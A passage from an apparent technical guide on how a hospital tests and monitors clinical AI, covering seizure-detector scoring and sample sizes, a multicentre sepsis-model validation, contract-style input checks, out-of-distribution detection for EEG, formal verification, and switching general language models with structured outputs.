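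The challenge calculated these scores for each patient and then averaged them, which can give a very different result from pooling all the seizures. Suppose a detector finds 18 of one patient's 20 seizures with two false alarms, but misses another patient's only seizure and raises four false alarms. Its F1 is 80% when the seizures are pooled and 45% when the two patients' scores are averaged. The average is more useful to a hospital that wants the detector to work for most patients.

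The best detector, Sz Transformer, had an F1 of 32%. For 15 of the 65 patients, none of the five leading detectors found a single seizure. Most developers had reported much higher figures from their own tests. Channel-adaptive's developers had reported 78% and Gradient Boost's 72%, but both detectors scored 7% in the challenge.

The 2025 paper had reported a score of 43% for the winner. Between the two versions, scores fell most for detectors that raise few alarms. That would happen if the first version had left out patients for whom a detector raised no alarm, because its precision for those patients is 0/0. A hospital should decide how to count such patients before it starts testing.

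F1 may also be the wrong measure for a particular ward. In the 2025 figures, the winner found 37% of seizures with about one false alarm a day, while the detector HySEIZa v2 found 72% with 29 a day. HySEIZa v2 had a much lower F1, but an intensive care unit that considers a missed seizure far worse than a false alarm might well prefer it. The unit would also have to measure how quickly the alarm comes. Under the SzCORE rules, an alarm that starts two minutes after the onset of a 90-second seizure still counts as a detection, even if a nurse needs it within one minute.

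The detectors made different mistakes. For 91% of the false alarms, fewer than a quarter of the detectors raised an alarm at the same point. A hospital therefore can't learn much about one detector's false alarms by testing another.

### The same detector in different places

Dan and colleagues also ran some of the detectors on public datasets under the same scoring rules. The table shows the F1 scores of four detectors that had not been trained on any of the three test sets.

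| Detector | Training data | Siena | SeizeIT1 | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eventNet | TUH | 53% | 22% | 14% |
| zhu-transformer | TUH | 48% | 11% | 19% |
| SeizUnet | TUH and SeizeIT2 | 20% | 32% | 11% |
| DynaSD | CHB-MIT and HUP | 17% | 7% | 6% |

TUH is a large collection from Temple University Hospital in the United States, and HUP contains recordings from electrodes inside the skull. eventNet's score was almost three quarters lower in the challenge than on the Siena recordings, although the model and input format were the same. SeizUnet did best on SeizeIT1, perhaps because its training data included SeizeIT2, which comes from the same Belgian university.

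Part of eventNet's fall comes from the base rate of seizures, which affects precision and therefore F1. The Siena recordings contain about nine seizures a day and SeizeIT1 about one. A detector that found 60% of seizures and raised eight false alarms a day in both places would have a precision of 40% and an F1 of 48% on Siena, but a precision of only 7% and an F1 of 13% on SeizeIT1. *LookAroundNet* (Sverrisson and Guðmundsson, 2026) reports that eventNet also raised more false alarms on SeizeIT1, 19.6 a day compared with 8.5 on Siena, although its sensitivity was similar, at 62% and 59%.

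These comparisons don't isolate the cause of the extra false alarms, because the patients, the equipment and the labelling all changed together. Patients at Siena stayed in bed as much as possible, whereas some in the challenge wore portable recorders and could move around. Clinicians used video to label the Siena seizures, while trained undergraduates labelled the TUH seizures that eventNet had learned from. The gap between the challenge scores and the developers' own figures is even harder to interpret, because developers had used different data, often held out from their training set, and not always the same measure. A fall from 78% to 7% therefore reflects a change in the scoring method as well as a change of patients.

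An experiment can separate some of these causes. *RobustSeiz* (Mohammadi and Zarei, 2026) tested eventNet, a seizure detector that does no filtering of its own. With seizures pooled across all patients, its F1 was 71% on TUH test recordings and 46% on Siena. Removing frequencies below 0.5 and above 40 hertz from the recordings raised the Siena score to 61% and hardly changed the TUH score. More than half of the gap therefore seems to have come from frequencies that a simple filter can remove. The finding is tentative because Siena has only 14 patients and the 95% interval around the original 46% ran from 26% to 68%.

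Newer detectors score higher, but their scores still vary by place. The best version of LookAroundNet, which averages three models, scored 69% on Siena and 47% on SeizeIT1. It scored 31% on home recordings, even though its training data included other recordings from the same collection.

Public scores can still help a hospital shortlist detectors if it chooses a dataset whose recordings resemble those from its own ward. Dan and colleagues compared how detectors ranked on each public dataset with how they ranked in the challenge. The rank correlation was 0.82 for SeizeIT1, which consists of long continuous recordings like the challenge data. It was 0.73 for Siena and 0.54 for TUH, whose recordings are short and selected.

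### Choose patients, then fix the pass mark

The hospital should build its own test set by sampling patients rather than windows, for example by using the complete recordings of everyone monitored on the ward over two months. A test set of hand-picked clear seizures and quiet stretches would leave out the chewing, loose electrodes and doubtful discharges that cause most of the trouble. The sample should include patients who had no seizures. Every patient in the challenge had at least one, so the challenge's false alarm rates may not apply to a ward where most patients have none.

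Neurologists then need to read the recordings in full, without seeing the detector's output. Reviewing only the alarms would save time, but it measures precision and cannot reveal missed seizures. Mohammadi and Zarei simulated badly attached electrodes and found that Sz Transformer's sensitivity fell from 57% to 6%, while its false alarms fell to 4% of their usual rate. Staff who checked only the alarms would have noticed fewer of them and might have concluded that the detector had improved.

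After the detector is scored, the neurologists should recheck its false alarms. Sverrisson and Guðmundsson found that some of the false alarms in their study were real seizures that the experts had missed. But if the neurologists correct only those labels, the detector's score can only go up, so they should also recheck a random sample of stretches without an alarm.

The hospital should write down the pass mark and fix the alarm threshold before anyone runs the test. The children's unit might require the detector to find at least 70% of seizures, raise the alarm within a minute of onset, and give no more than ten false alarms per patient per day. If the hospital wants to tune the threshold, it should use patients who are not in the test, just as a supplier should when choosing between checkpoints. One team in the challenge submitted the same method, S4Seizure, with three thresholds. In the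 2025 figures, the three versions found 30%, 49% and 56% of seizures, with 2, 7 and 13 false alarms a day respectively.

### How many seizures are enough

Suppose the detector finds 40 of 50 seizures. Its measured sensitivity is 80%, but another 50 seizures would probably give a somewhat different figure. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For a measured proportion p among n independent seizures, it runs between the two values of

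(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z = 1.96 gives a 95% interval.

| Seizures detected | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

If the unit wants good evidence that the true sensitivity is at least 70%, 40 out of 50 is not enough, because the interval extends down to 67%. The detector would have to find at least 42 of the 50. The unit should specify whether the pass mark applies to the measured sensitivity or to the lower end of the interval.

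Like windows, seizures from the same patient are rarely independent. If each patient has m seizures and the correlation between results for the same patient is ρ, the usual correction divides the number of seizures by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose the 50 seizures came from ten patients with five each, and ρ is 0.3. The divisor is 2.2, so the test gives about as much information as 23 independent seizures, and the interval widens to 60–91%. If ρ is 1, the test gives as much information as ten, one for each patient. With ρ = 0.3, no patient can count for more than 3.3 independent seizures, so longer recordings of the same patients soon stop helping and the hospital gains more by adding patients.

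The effect can be large in real data. On the TUH test recordings, Sz Transformer found 195 of 340 seizures, or 57%. Treating the seizures as independent gives an interval of 52% to 62%. Mohammadi and Zarei instead drew 43 patients at random from the 43 in the sample, allowing repeats, and recalculated the sensitivity. They did this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results ran from 40% to 72%, a range about three times as wide. The same method works for F1 and false alarms per day, and a hospital's analyst can program it in a few lines.

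Recording enough seizures takes a long time. Patients in the challenge had one about every 11 hours, so 50 seizures would require roughly 550 hours of EEG for neurologists to read. Convulsions are rarer. *An ESP32-S3 Multimodal Wearable Sensor Platform with Embedded XGBoost* reports a test of a wearable detector in which 2,644 hours of recording contained only 18 convulsions. The detector found 12 of them, so the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 44% to 84%.

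### Report results for each group of patients

An average can hide poor results for children or another group, so the hospital should report sensitivity and false alarms separately by age and by the main diagnoses. It should list the groups in advance so that nobody can select only those with good results. It should also report results for each patient. In Sverrisson and Guðmundsson's home recordings, a few with poor signals produced a disproportionate share of the false alarms, a problem that better-attached electrodes might solve.

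Each group needs its own sample size. If only ten of the 50 seizures come from children and the detector finds eight, the interval for children is 49% to 94%, which is too wide to support a decision. *Prospective Study of a Multimodal Convulsive Seizure Detection Wearable System* planned for this by calculating a minimum of 17 adults and 17 children with seizures, after allowing for several seizures per patient.

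Even a small group can reveal a complete failure. *Point-of-Care Electroencephalography in Acute Neurological Care* summarises a 2023 study of 21 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, who were monitored with a commercial EEG system with automatic seizure detection. A specialist who reviewed the recordings found seizures in four patients, but the software flagged none of them. The confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 0% to 49%, so the true value is very uncertain, but the result is clear evidence against relying on the software for such patients.

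Studies sometimes leave out a group for good reasons, and a buyer may overlook this. *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone* reports that a detector based on heart rhythm, with cut-offs fixed beforehand, found 38 of 42 seizures (90.5%, confidence interval 77.4% to 97.3%). But of the 36 patients with seizures, the figure covers only the 17 whose seizures affect the heart in a suitable way. A hospital that gave the device to all 36 should expect a lower detection rate.

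### A sepsis model at four US health systems

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested a model from Epic, a company that makes hospital record systems. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 minutes. The study covered 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had already fine-tuned the model on its own past patients.

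The model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that its supplier, Epic, had reported. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases varied much more.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

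If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and nothing in the model's interface would have shown this. Epic also advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, and the test showed that 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis during that time. The study excluded these patients. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there at the threshold of 14.

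*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined a different model in two children's emergency departments and found that it performed worse than its supplier had reported. Even so, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner after the hospitals introduced it. This compares the periods before and after the model's introduction, so other changes may have contributed, but it suggests that a model can be less accurate than advertised and still be worth using. The hospital should therefore base its pass mark on the ward's needs rather than the supplier's figures.

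### Run the model silently before acting on it

The four health systems tested Epic's model while its alerts were already reaching staff, which can distort the result. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which makes the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues think the effect was probably small, since the hospitals had already used an older version and their sepsis rates did not change. They would have preferred to test both versions with the alerts hidden, but the hospitals already depended on them.

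A seizure detector could distort its own test in a similar way. If its alarm leads a nurse to give a drug that stops a seizure after eight seconds, the seizure is shorter than the ten-second minimum, so the correct alarm counts as false.

A hospital that is not yet using a detector can avoid this with a silent run, also called shadow mode. The detector processes live recordings and stores its alarms where staff can't see them, while patients receive their usual care. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London did this with a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay in hospital. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, the model ran for six months and 1,052 admissions, and the researchers then compared its predictions with the actual lengths of stay.

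A silent run can also reveal faults that a test on stored files misses, such as the live system losing part of a recording or delivering its output too late. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends checking for these faults and counting how often the model receives data from patients it was not designed for. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a review of silent trials that found no formal guidance as of 2026, so hospitals have to work out many of the details themselves.

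The silent run can't show whether nurses will respond to the alarms or how they will cope with the false ones. The hospital needs a supervised trial on a few beds to find that out, after the detector has passed. The hospital should also repeat the labelled test from time to time, even if the supplier changes nothing. *Validation is not enough* followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months and found that their behaviour changed as conditions around them changed, even though their models, thresholds and intended uses stayed the same.

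## Turn the conditions of use into automatic checks

Once a detector has passed its trial, the hospital knows many of the conditions under which it works, such as the sampling rate, the electrode order and the ages of the patients tested. But conditions can change suddenly if a technician replaces an amplifier, a software update alters a filter, or the unit admits a newborn when the youngest patient tested was three years old. Nobody will check the conditions by hand before every ten-second window, so a program has to do it.

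Software engineers can state such conditions using design by contract, a method Bertrand Meyer set out in a 1992 article. The caller must meet a component's precondition, and the component must then meet its postcondition. Suppose a function converts recordings to 256 hertz. Its precondition is that the original has at least 256 samples a second, and its postcondition is that the result has exactly 256. A program that passes in a recording at 200 hertz is at fault, but if it passes in one at 512 and gets back 300 samples a second, the function is at fault. *Model-Driven Data Contracts for Digital Twin Services* (2026) stresses this ability to trace a failure to one party. It adds that engineers can compare contracts before running anything. For example, a tool can report a conflict if the amplifier's software guarantees 512 hertz and the detector requires 256.

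Tracing blame gets harder when the component is a trained model. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), which deals with AI agents, the classic method assumes that the caller can check the precondition and that the component's behaviour is knowable in principle. But a hospital can't be certain that a window resembles the training data, and no supplier can promise that every label will be right. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes agent contracts that require a condition to hold with a stated probability instead of always. MLGuard applies a similar approach to ordinary models.

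### The sample contract for a seizure detector

Wong and colleagues give a sample contract that names the model file, its documentation and its training recordings, and then sets three conditions.

| Condition | Type | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The data match a schema for the standard electrode positions at 256 hertz | Precondition | Raise an exception |
| The data are distributed like the training recordings, judged by an out-of-distribution detector with a threshold of 0.95 | Precondition | Log a warning |
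| The output probabilities sum to one | Postcondition | Raise an exception |

An exception is an error that stops the call unless the calling program handles it. MLGuard would use the contract to train the out-of-distribution detector and generate a wrapper, which is code that receives each input, runs the checks and calls the model.

The schema check would catch the Datteln recordings, which are at 200 hertz, if the sampling rate was recorded correctly in their files. The postcondition mainly catches decoding mistakes, such as using raw scores as probabilities. Most classifiers end with a step that forces the probabilities to sum to one, so a detector that gave every child a 50% chance of a seizure would pass. None of the conditions tests whether the label is right. The contract also has no entry for the patient's age, although Wong and colleagues themselves warn that it can matter.

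The 2023 paper is a proposal and contains no evaluation. Wong and colleagues planned to define the contract language, then build a prototype and compare it with other ways of writing checks, and finally study its use in companies.

Four of them later worked on a related design. *ML-On-Rails* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2024) describes a wrapper that validates the input, checks for deliberate attacks and unfamiliar data, runs the model and explains its output. The paper demonstrates the wrapper in an app that suggests exercise to people with type 2 diabetes. One model uses smartwatch data to detect whether the user is sitting, walking or jogging, and a language model writes the suggestion. When the sensor data were corrupted, the wrapper flagged them as unfamiliar and the app gave no advice. This was a single demonstration, without figures for how many faults the wrapper catches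 or how often it blocks good data.

A follow-up, *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 30 practitioners. Nineteen named silent failure, in which a model gives wrong answers without raising an error, as one of their main problems. Nineteen also said they learn about a model's faults from users' complaints and other feedback. After seeing an example of ML-On-Rails, 24 of the 30 agreed that its check for unfamiliar data was effective. This result reflects opinion. The check described in the paper also relies on the model's own confidence, a method that works badly on EEG.

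### What a program can decide and what it can only estimate

The hospital can sort its own conditions by how reliably a program can check them.

| A program can decide | A program can only estimate | A person or later labels must settle |
|---|---|---|
| The file gives a rate of 256 hertz | Whether a window resembles the training data | Whether an alarm was a real seizure |
| All 19 electrode names are present and in order | Whether two electrodes are plugged in the wrong way round | Whether the detector still finds 70% of seizures |
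| No channel stays flat for ten seconds | Whether this month's patients differ from those in the test | Whether the neurologists still use the same criteria |
| The patient's recorded age is within the tested range | Whether the detector is likely to be wrong about this window | Whether an eight-second discharge needs treatment |

Even for the conditions in the left-hand column, a program can verify only the record's contents. It can confirm that the file lists a sampling rate of 256 hertz, but not that the amplifier sampled at that rate.

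Most data-validation tools work on this column. With Deequ, developed at Amazon, engineers declare constraints on their data, for example that a column has no missing values. Google's TensorFlow Data Validation can suggest a schema and constraints, and Data Linter checks for miscoded values, outliers and scaling problems. Wong and colleagues object that most such tools use deterministic rules and only warn about bad data. They add that TensorFlow Data Validation leaves developers to build and configure their own out-of-distribution detector. These criticisms are fair, but the tools are still worth using, because a rule about the patient's age takes one line to write and gives a clear pass or fail.

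Engineers can also check the code that prepares the data. *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?* (2023) found that most contracts for machine learning libraries resemble traditional ones, but that breaking them often leads to poor accuracy instead of a crash. *Data-aware Static Analysis* (2026) describes a tool that looks for such mistakes without running the whole program. It finds the line that loads the dataset, reads a random sample and tests whether it has the properties later steps require. If the program transforms the data before those steps, the tool relies on a written guarantee for each transformation.

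### How an out-of-distribution detector works

The simplest check for unfamiliar data uses the model's own confidence. The wrapper treats a window as unfamiliar if the seizure detector's highest class probability is low. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this often fails. A network can learn to tell cars from trucks without learning what distinguishes either from a dog, so it may confidently call a dog a truck. In the paper's tests of 14 image models, confidence-based methods with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

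Another approach is to train a generative model on EEG without labels and use it to assign each window a likelihood. Rejecting low-likelihood windows as unfamiliar can fail badly, because unfamiliar windows can also get high likelihoods. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) found that completely flat signals got the highest likelihoods of all. A similar thing happens with random numbers. If you draw 3,800 numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the combination with the highest probability density is all zeros, but nearly every set you draw lies far from it, at a distance of about √3,800, or 62.

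The MLGuard contract names a method that tries to correct for this, from *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019). It trains a second generative model on randomly corrupted copies of the data, so that this model learns only general background features. The score for an input x is

log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p is the original model and p₀ the background model. Anything that raises both likelihoods equally cancels out, and a low score suggests unfamiliar data. Ren and colleagues developed the method for bacterial DNA and also tried it on images. Bomatter and Gouk did not include it in their EEG comparison, so the choice in the sample contract remains untested there.

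The best method overall in that comparison was Signal in the Noise (SITN), which Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) introduced in a paper of that name. It works as follows for two-second windows with 19 channels and 100 samples a second.

1. Train a network to turn 3,800 random numbers into a realistic EEG window through a smooth, reversible transformation.
2. Run the transformation backwards on a new window to get 3,800 numbers. If the window comes from the training distribution and the network is perfect, they will be independent draws from the standard bell curve.
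3. Measure how far the numbers depart from that curve, using a standard test called Anderson–Darling.
4. Look for repeating patterns by calculating how strongly each frequency is present in the list. For independent draws, the standard deviation of these strengths divided by their mean is about 1, and patterns push it higher.
5. Convert each of the two measurements into a rank from 0 to 1 among familiar windows set aside for this purpose, and keep the larger rank.
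6. Flag the window if that rank is above a threshold.

The supplier sets the threshold using only familiar data, so it doesn't need examples of every future fault, which nobody could collect. However, it has to base the threshold on the combined score. If the two measurements were independent and the method flagged a window whenever either one exceeded 0.99, it would flag 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, of familiar windows instead of 1%. Bomatter and colleagues prove that their procedure controls this false positive rate even if the network is imperfect, but a poor network makes the method miss more unfamiliar data.

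### What it catches in EEG and what it misses

Bomatter and Gouk took recordings from Temple University Hospital, made changes to them that could happen in practice, and tested whether each method could tell the altered windows from the originals. The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that the method rates an altered window as more unusual than an original one.

| Alteration | Model's confidence | Likelihood | SITN |
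|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled at 200 hertz instead of 100 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Two channels swapped | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Different reference electrode (Cz) | 0.52 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Frequencies below 2 hertz weakened | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Frequencies above 15 hertz weakened | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The likelihood's score of 0.02 means that removing fast activity almost always made a window look more normal. The model's confidence performed close to chance throughout. SITN did far better but was weak on two swapped channels and on the loss of slow waves.

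The checks also helped a model that classifies EEG as normal or abnormal. The model classified 80.5% of ordinary windows correctly. When half the windows had the wrong sampling rate, overall accuracy fell to 67.5%, which implies an accuracy of only 54.5% on the altered windows. With SITN as a filter, fewer than 1% of the altered windows got through, and accuracy on the accepted windows rose to 80.7%. The filter also rejected 1.5% of ordinary windows, although its target was 1%, so a hospital should expect the actual rejection rate to differ somewhat from the one it sets.

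These were artificial faults, and real differences between patients may be much harder to detect. Bomatter and Gouk trained SITN on recordings from a Korean hospital in which only 14 of 950 people were under 50, then applied it to the American recordings. Younger people did not get clearly higher scores. The result is exploratory, but it suggests that a children's unit shouldn't rely on such a detector to flag patients who are too young. The hospital already has each patient's date of birth, so it can check age directly.

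A model can also be right about an unfamiliar window. In a small experiment on imagined hand movements, Bomatter and Gouk trained a classifier and SITN on one person and tested them on eight others. SITN clearly separated all eight from the first person. The classifier's accuracy dropped considerably for six of them, but for the other two it was higher than for the first person.

For a seizure detector, the opposite problem may be worse, because seizures are rare and unusual. With the Korean training data, SITN tended to give abnormal recordings somewhat higher scores than normal ones. A wrapper that discarded every flagged window could therefore discard some of the seizures the detector is meant to find.

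Li and colleagues doubt that generative models offer a principled way to detect unfamiliar inputs. Such a model estimates how probable a window is under the training distribution, but deciding whether the window came from a different distribution also depends on what the alternatives look like. In some of their tests, models that described familiar images better were worse at detecting unfamiliar ones. SITN doesn't use the likelihood as its score, so it avoids the failure with flat signals, but the general problem still applies. The hospital should therefore test the check as well as the detector, by planting faults in its own recordings and counting how many the check catches.

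### 1,080 false warnings a day

A day contains 21,600 four-second windows. A check that wrongly fires on 5% of them would produce 1,080 false warnings a day for each patient's set of channels, or one every 80 seconds. Checking each of the 19 channels separately would produce 20,520 a day. *Real world testing and cost‐effectiveness analysis of subcutaneous EEG (REAL‐ASE)* cites a review in which seizure detectors had a median of 0.3 false detections an hour, or about seven a day. Even the check on the whole set of channels would give 150 times as many false warnings as that.

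The threshold of 0.95 in the MLGuard contract could have this effect. Wong and colleagues don't define the number. If it means that a window must look stranger than 95% of familiar windows to trigger a warning, 5% of familiar windows will trigger a false warning. If it means a 95% probability that the window is unfamiliar, calculating it also requires an estimate of how common unfamiliar windows are, just as a nurse needs the base rate of seizures to interpret an alarm. Whoever writes such a contract should state how many false warnings it allows per patient per day.

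Raising the threshold reduces the number of warnings, but a check that fires on 1% of familiar windows still gives 216 a day. To give only one a day, it can fire on no more than one familiar window in 21,600. The supplier needs a lot of data to find that threshold, because even 100 days of normal EEG would contain only about 100 windows above it.

Pooling over time works better for faults that last. A wrong sampling rate affects every window, so the hospital can wait and count the flagged windows over an hour. A check with a 5% false-alarm rate wrongly flags about 45 of the 900 windows in an hour. If the windows were independent, the count would have a standard deviation of 6.5 and would reach 72 by chance about once every 500 days per patient. A fault that raised the flagged share to 12% would almost always push the hourly count past 72.

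Windows from the same patient are not independent. With a correlation of 0.1 between them, the correction used earlier for seizures from one patient reduces 900 windows to the equivalent of ten independent ones. A child with an unusual but harmless rhythm might exceed the limit every hour. The hospital should therefore set the limit from the hourly counts of flagged windows in patients whose recordings are known to be sound. Pooling also hides short faults, since an electrode that comes loose for one minute adds at most 15 flagged windows. A rule that checks directly for flat or clipped channels is better for detecting them.

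### Refuse, warn or hand over to a person

The right response to a failed check depends on what the user loses when the model gives no output. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) describes a brain-computer interface that does not carry out a command when the brain signal is unfamiliar. The user can usually try again. But if a seizure detector does not label a window, it may miss the seizure, and a nurse who sees no alert can't tell whether the patient is well or the detector has stopped working.

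Refusing to run makes sense when the sampling rate is wrong, because the labels would be meaningless and a technician can fix the problem before monitoring begins. The screen must then show that the detector is off. A logged warning is safe only if someone reads the log, which is unlikely if each bed adds 1,080 lines a day.

The hospital has to set aside time for a neurologist to read doubtful windows. Flagging 5% of windows leaves 72 minutes of EEG to read per patient per day. Bomatter and Gouk tried a system that withholds its answer if SITN flags the window or if the model's estimated chance of being right is below 60%. The second check is useful because the model's confidence does indicate which familiar windows are difficult. Accuracy on ordinary windows rose from 80.5% to 84.1%, but the system withheld 13.1% of its answers. On a ward, that would leave more than three hours of EEG to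 read per patient per day. In the REAL-ASE trial, which uses electrodes under the skin, technicians remove suspected false detections before a doctor sees the results.

In the children's unit, the system could reasonably reject recordings that break a definite rule and call a technician when the hourly count stays high. If the detector labels an unfamiliar window as a seizure, the alarm would still sound, with a note that the signal looks unusual.

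The error message should also identify the problem. ML-On-Rails uses HTTP status codes. It returns 400 for input in the wrong format and 500, the code for an internal server error, for unfamiliar data. Using 500 for unfamiliar data is an odd choice, because an engineer who sees it will probably look for a fault in the supplier's software when the cause may be the hospital's amplifier. Some practitioners in the survey found the error messages too general and suggested separate codes for caller and server problems.

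### Formal verification proves more about less

The strongest machine-checkable specifications for neural networks come from formal verification, in which a program proves that a property holds for every input in a region, including inputs that nobody has tested. Robustness around a known input x₀, described in words earlier, has the form

for every input x: if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ.

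Here ‖x − x₀‖ is the distance between two inputs, so the part after "if" is the precondition and the rest is the postcondition.

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose a detector calculates the score 0.8r + 0.2m, where r is the strength of rhythmic discharges and m is muscle activity, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds 0.5. For a window with r = 0.9 and m = 0.5, the score is 0.82. If each value can change by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72, so the alarm sounds for every window in that region. For r = 0.6 and m = 0.4, the score is 0.56, but the same changes can lower it to 0.46, so the verifier would report r = 0.5 and m = 0.3 as a counterexample.

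In a real network, many verifiers pass such ranges from layer to layer. The calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones, so if the result is inconclusive, the verifier splits the region into smaller pieces and tries again. In *VNN-COMP 2025*, the field's annual competition, a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

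The competition still includes ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance network described in the first section. Engineers can write each of its nine properties as a range for every input and a condition on the advice. The ranges describe situations that pilots could recognise, and a proof covers every case within them. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that gaps remain, because verifiers may model the network with exact real numbers while the computer running it rounds, and because a proof about the network does not cover the code that encodes its inputs (the embedding gap).

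Ten seconds of EEG contain 48,640 numbers, and a range for each would mostly describe noise. Without a definition of realistic inputs, engineers fall back on small regions around known examples. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found that none of the test images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, fell inside the regions that could be verified around training images. Enlarging the regions doesn't help, because before they reach the test images, they include altered images that the network misclassifies.

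### A second network as the specification

If nobody can write down what a stop sign looks like in pixels, perhaps a network can stand in for the definition. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, propose training a separate "specification network" g to recognise stop signs, and then proving about the driving network f that

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

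For the hospital, g would detect seizures, and f would have to raise the alarm whenever g detected one. Xie and colleagues suggest that companies could share networks like g or that regulators could supply them.

One objection is that this is circular, because the proof shows that f agrees with g, which is another trained model without a specification. If g misses every seizure without movement, f can miss them all and still pass. If g detects 80% of a ward's seizures, the proof guarantees only that f detects those same seizures, and the hospital has to test g on labelled recordings to learn that figure. If g were reliable enough to define a seizure, the hospital could just use g instead of f.

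There are partial answers. A specification network could be too slow for live use, or do one narrow job for a system that does much more, as in the car. Xie and colleagues also advise training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. This makes shared mistakes less likely, but both networks could still learn from neurologists who disagree about the same discharges.

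Geng and colleagues derive the specification from the network being verified. Each neuron is either on or off for a given input, and images of the same digit tend to switch many of the same neurons on and off. The researchers record which neurons behave consistently for a digit and call this an activation pattern. They then use a verifier to try to prove that the network assigns that digit's label to every input with the pattern. For MNIST, verified patterns covered up to 84% of the test images.

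Stricter patterns match fewer images of other digits but miss more zeros. The loosest pattern for zero matched 967 of the 980 zeros in the test set, along with 20 images of other digits. A stricter one matched 775 zeros and one image of another digit, and the strictest matched 111 zeros and nothing else. A hospital could use such a pattern as a precondition and trust the detector only on windows that match.

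But the pattern comes from the same network as the prediction, so proving that the network will classify an image as a zero doesn't prove that the image is one. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that matches their verified pattern for 1. They offer it as evidence that labels can be imperfect, and the image may well be ambiguous, but the proof doesn't show which reading is right. Inputs unlike the training data could match a pattern too. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and found that its internal features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. If a seizure detector had learned to recognise muscle activity, chewing might produce its activation pattern for a seizure, and the detector would then raise a false alarm even though the pattern had been verified.

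## Choose or replace a general-purpose language model

A seizure detector's interface fixes the size of its input, but a general-purpose language model takes text and returns text, so almost any request passes the type check. The hospital could write out the 48,640 voltages in ten seconds of EEG as text, add "Is this a seizure?", and probably get a fluent answer. It would also get an answer if it sent unrelated text by mistake.

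Suppose the hospital has a job that suits text better. Its neurologists write a report on every EEG, and it wants a model to read each report and record in a database whether the patient had any seizures, how many, and how long the longest lasted. Every language model on the market has an interface that fits this job.

### Three changed lines replace the model

Google's *OpenAI compatibility* explains how to use Gemini models through OpenAI's software libraries. A developer changes only the access key, the web address and the model's name. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes much the same change for Claude models.

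The program will run, but the new model may not receive the same request. Anthropic's compatibility layer ignores the random seed and the setting that requires a particular output format, and it drops audio. It also moves instructions placed later in a conversation to the start. Most unsupported settings produce no error message. Anthropic offers the layer mainly for testing and comparing models, and warns that a heavily adjusted prompt is probably tuned to OpenAI's models. A hospital that compares two models this way could be requiring only one of them to follow its output format.

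### What a required format guarantees

Programs often request a language model's output in JSON, a text format that stores values under names. The developer supplies a schema that lists each name and the type of its value. The hospital's schema might require "seizure_seen" to be true or false and "seizure_count" to be a whole number. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises valid JSON with the right types and every required field. Anthropic uses constrained decoding, in which software rules out any next piece of text that would break the schema. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* makes a similar promise, except when the model refuses to answer or the output reaches its length limit.

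The promise covers only the form of the answer, so an entry with "seizure_seen" false and a count of 0 fits the schema even if the report describes two seizures. A schema can even cause mistakes. OpenAI warns that a model may invent values to fill the fields when the input is unrelated to them. If somebody submits a heart scan report, the hospital's schema still allows only true or false for "seizure_seen". The hospital should add a third value for "not stated" and explain in the prompt when to use it.

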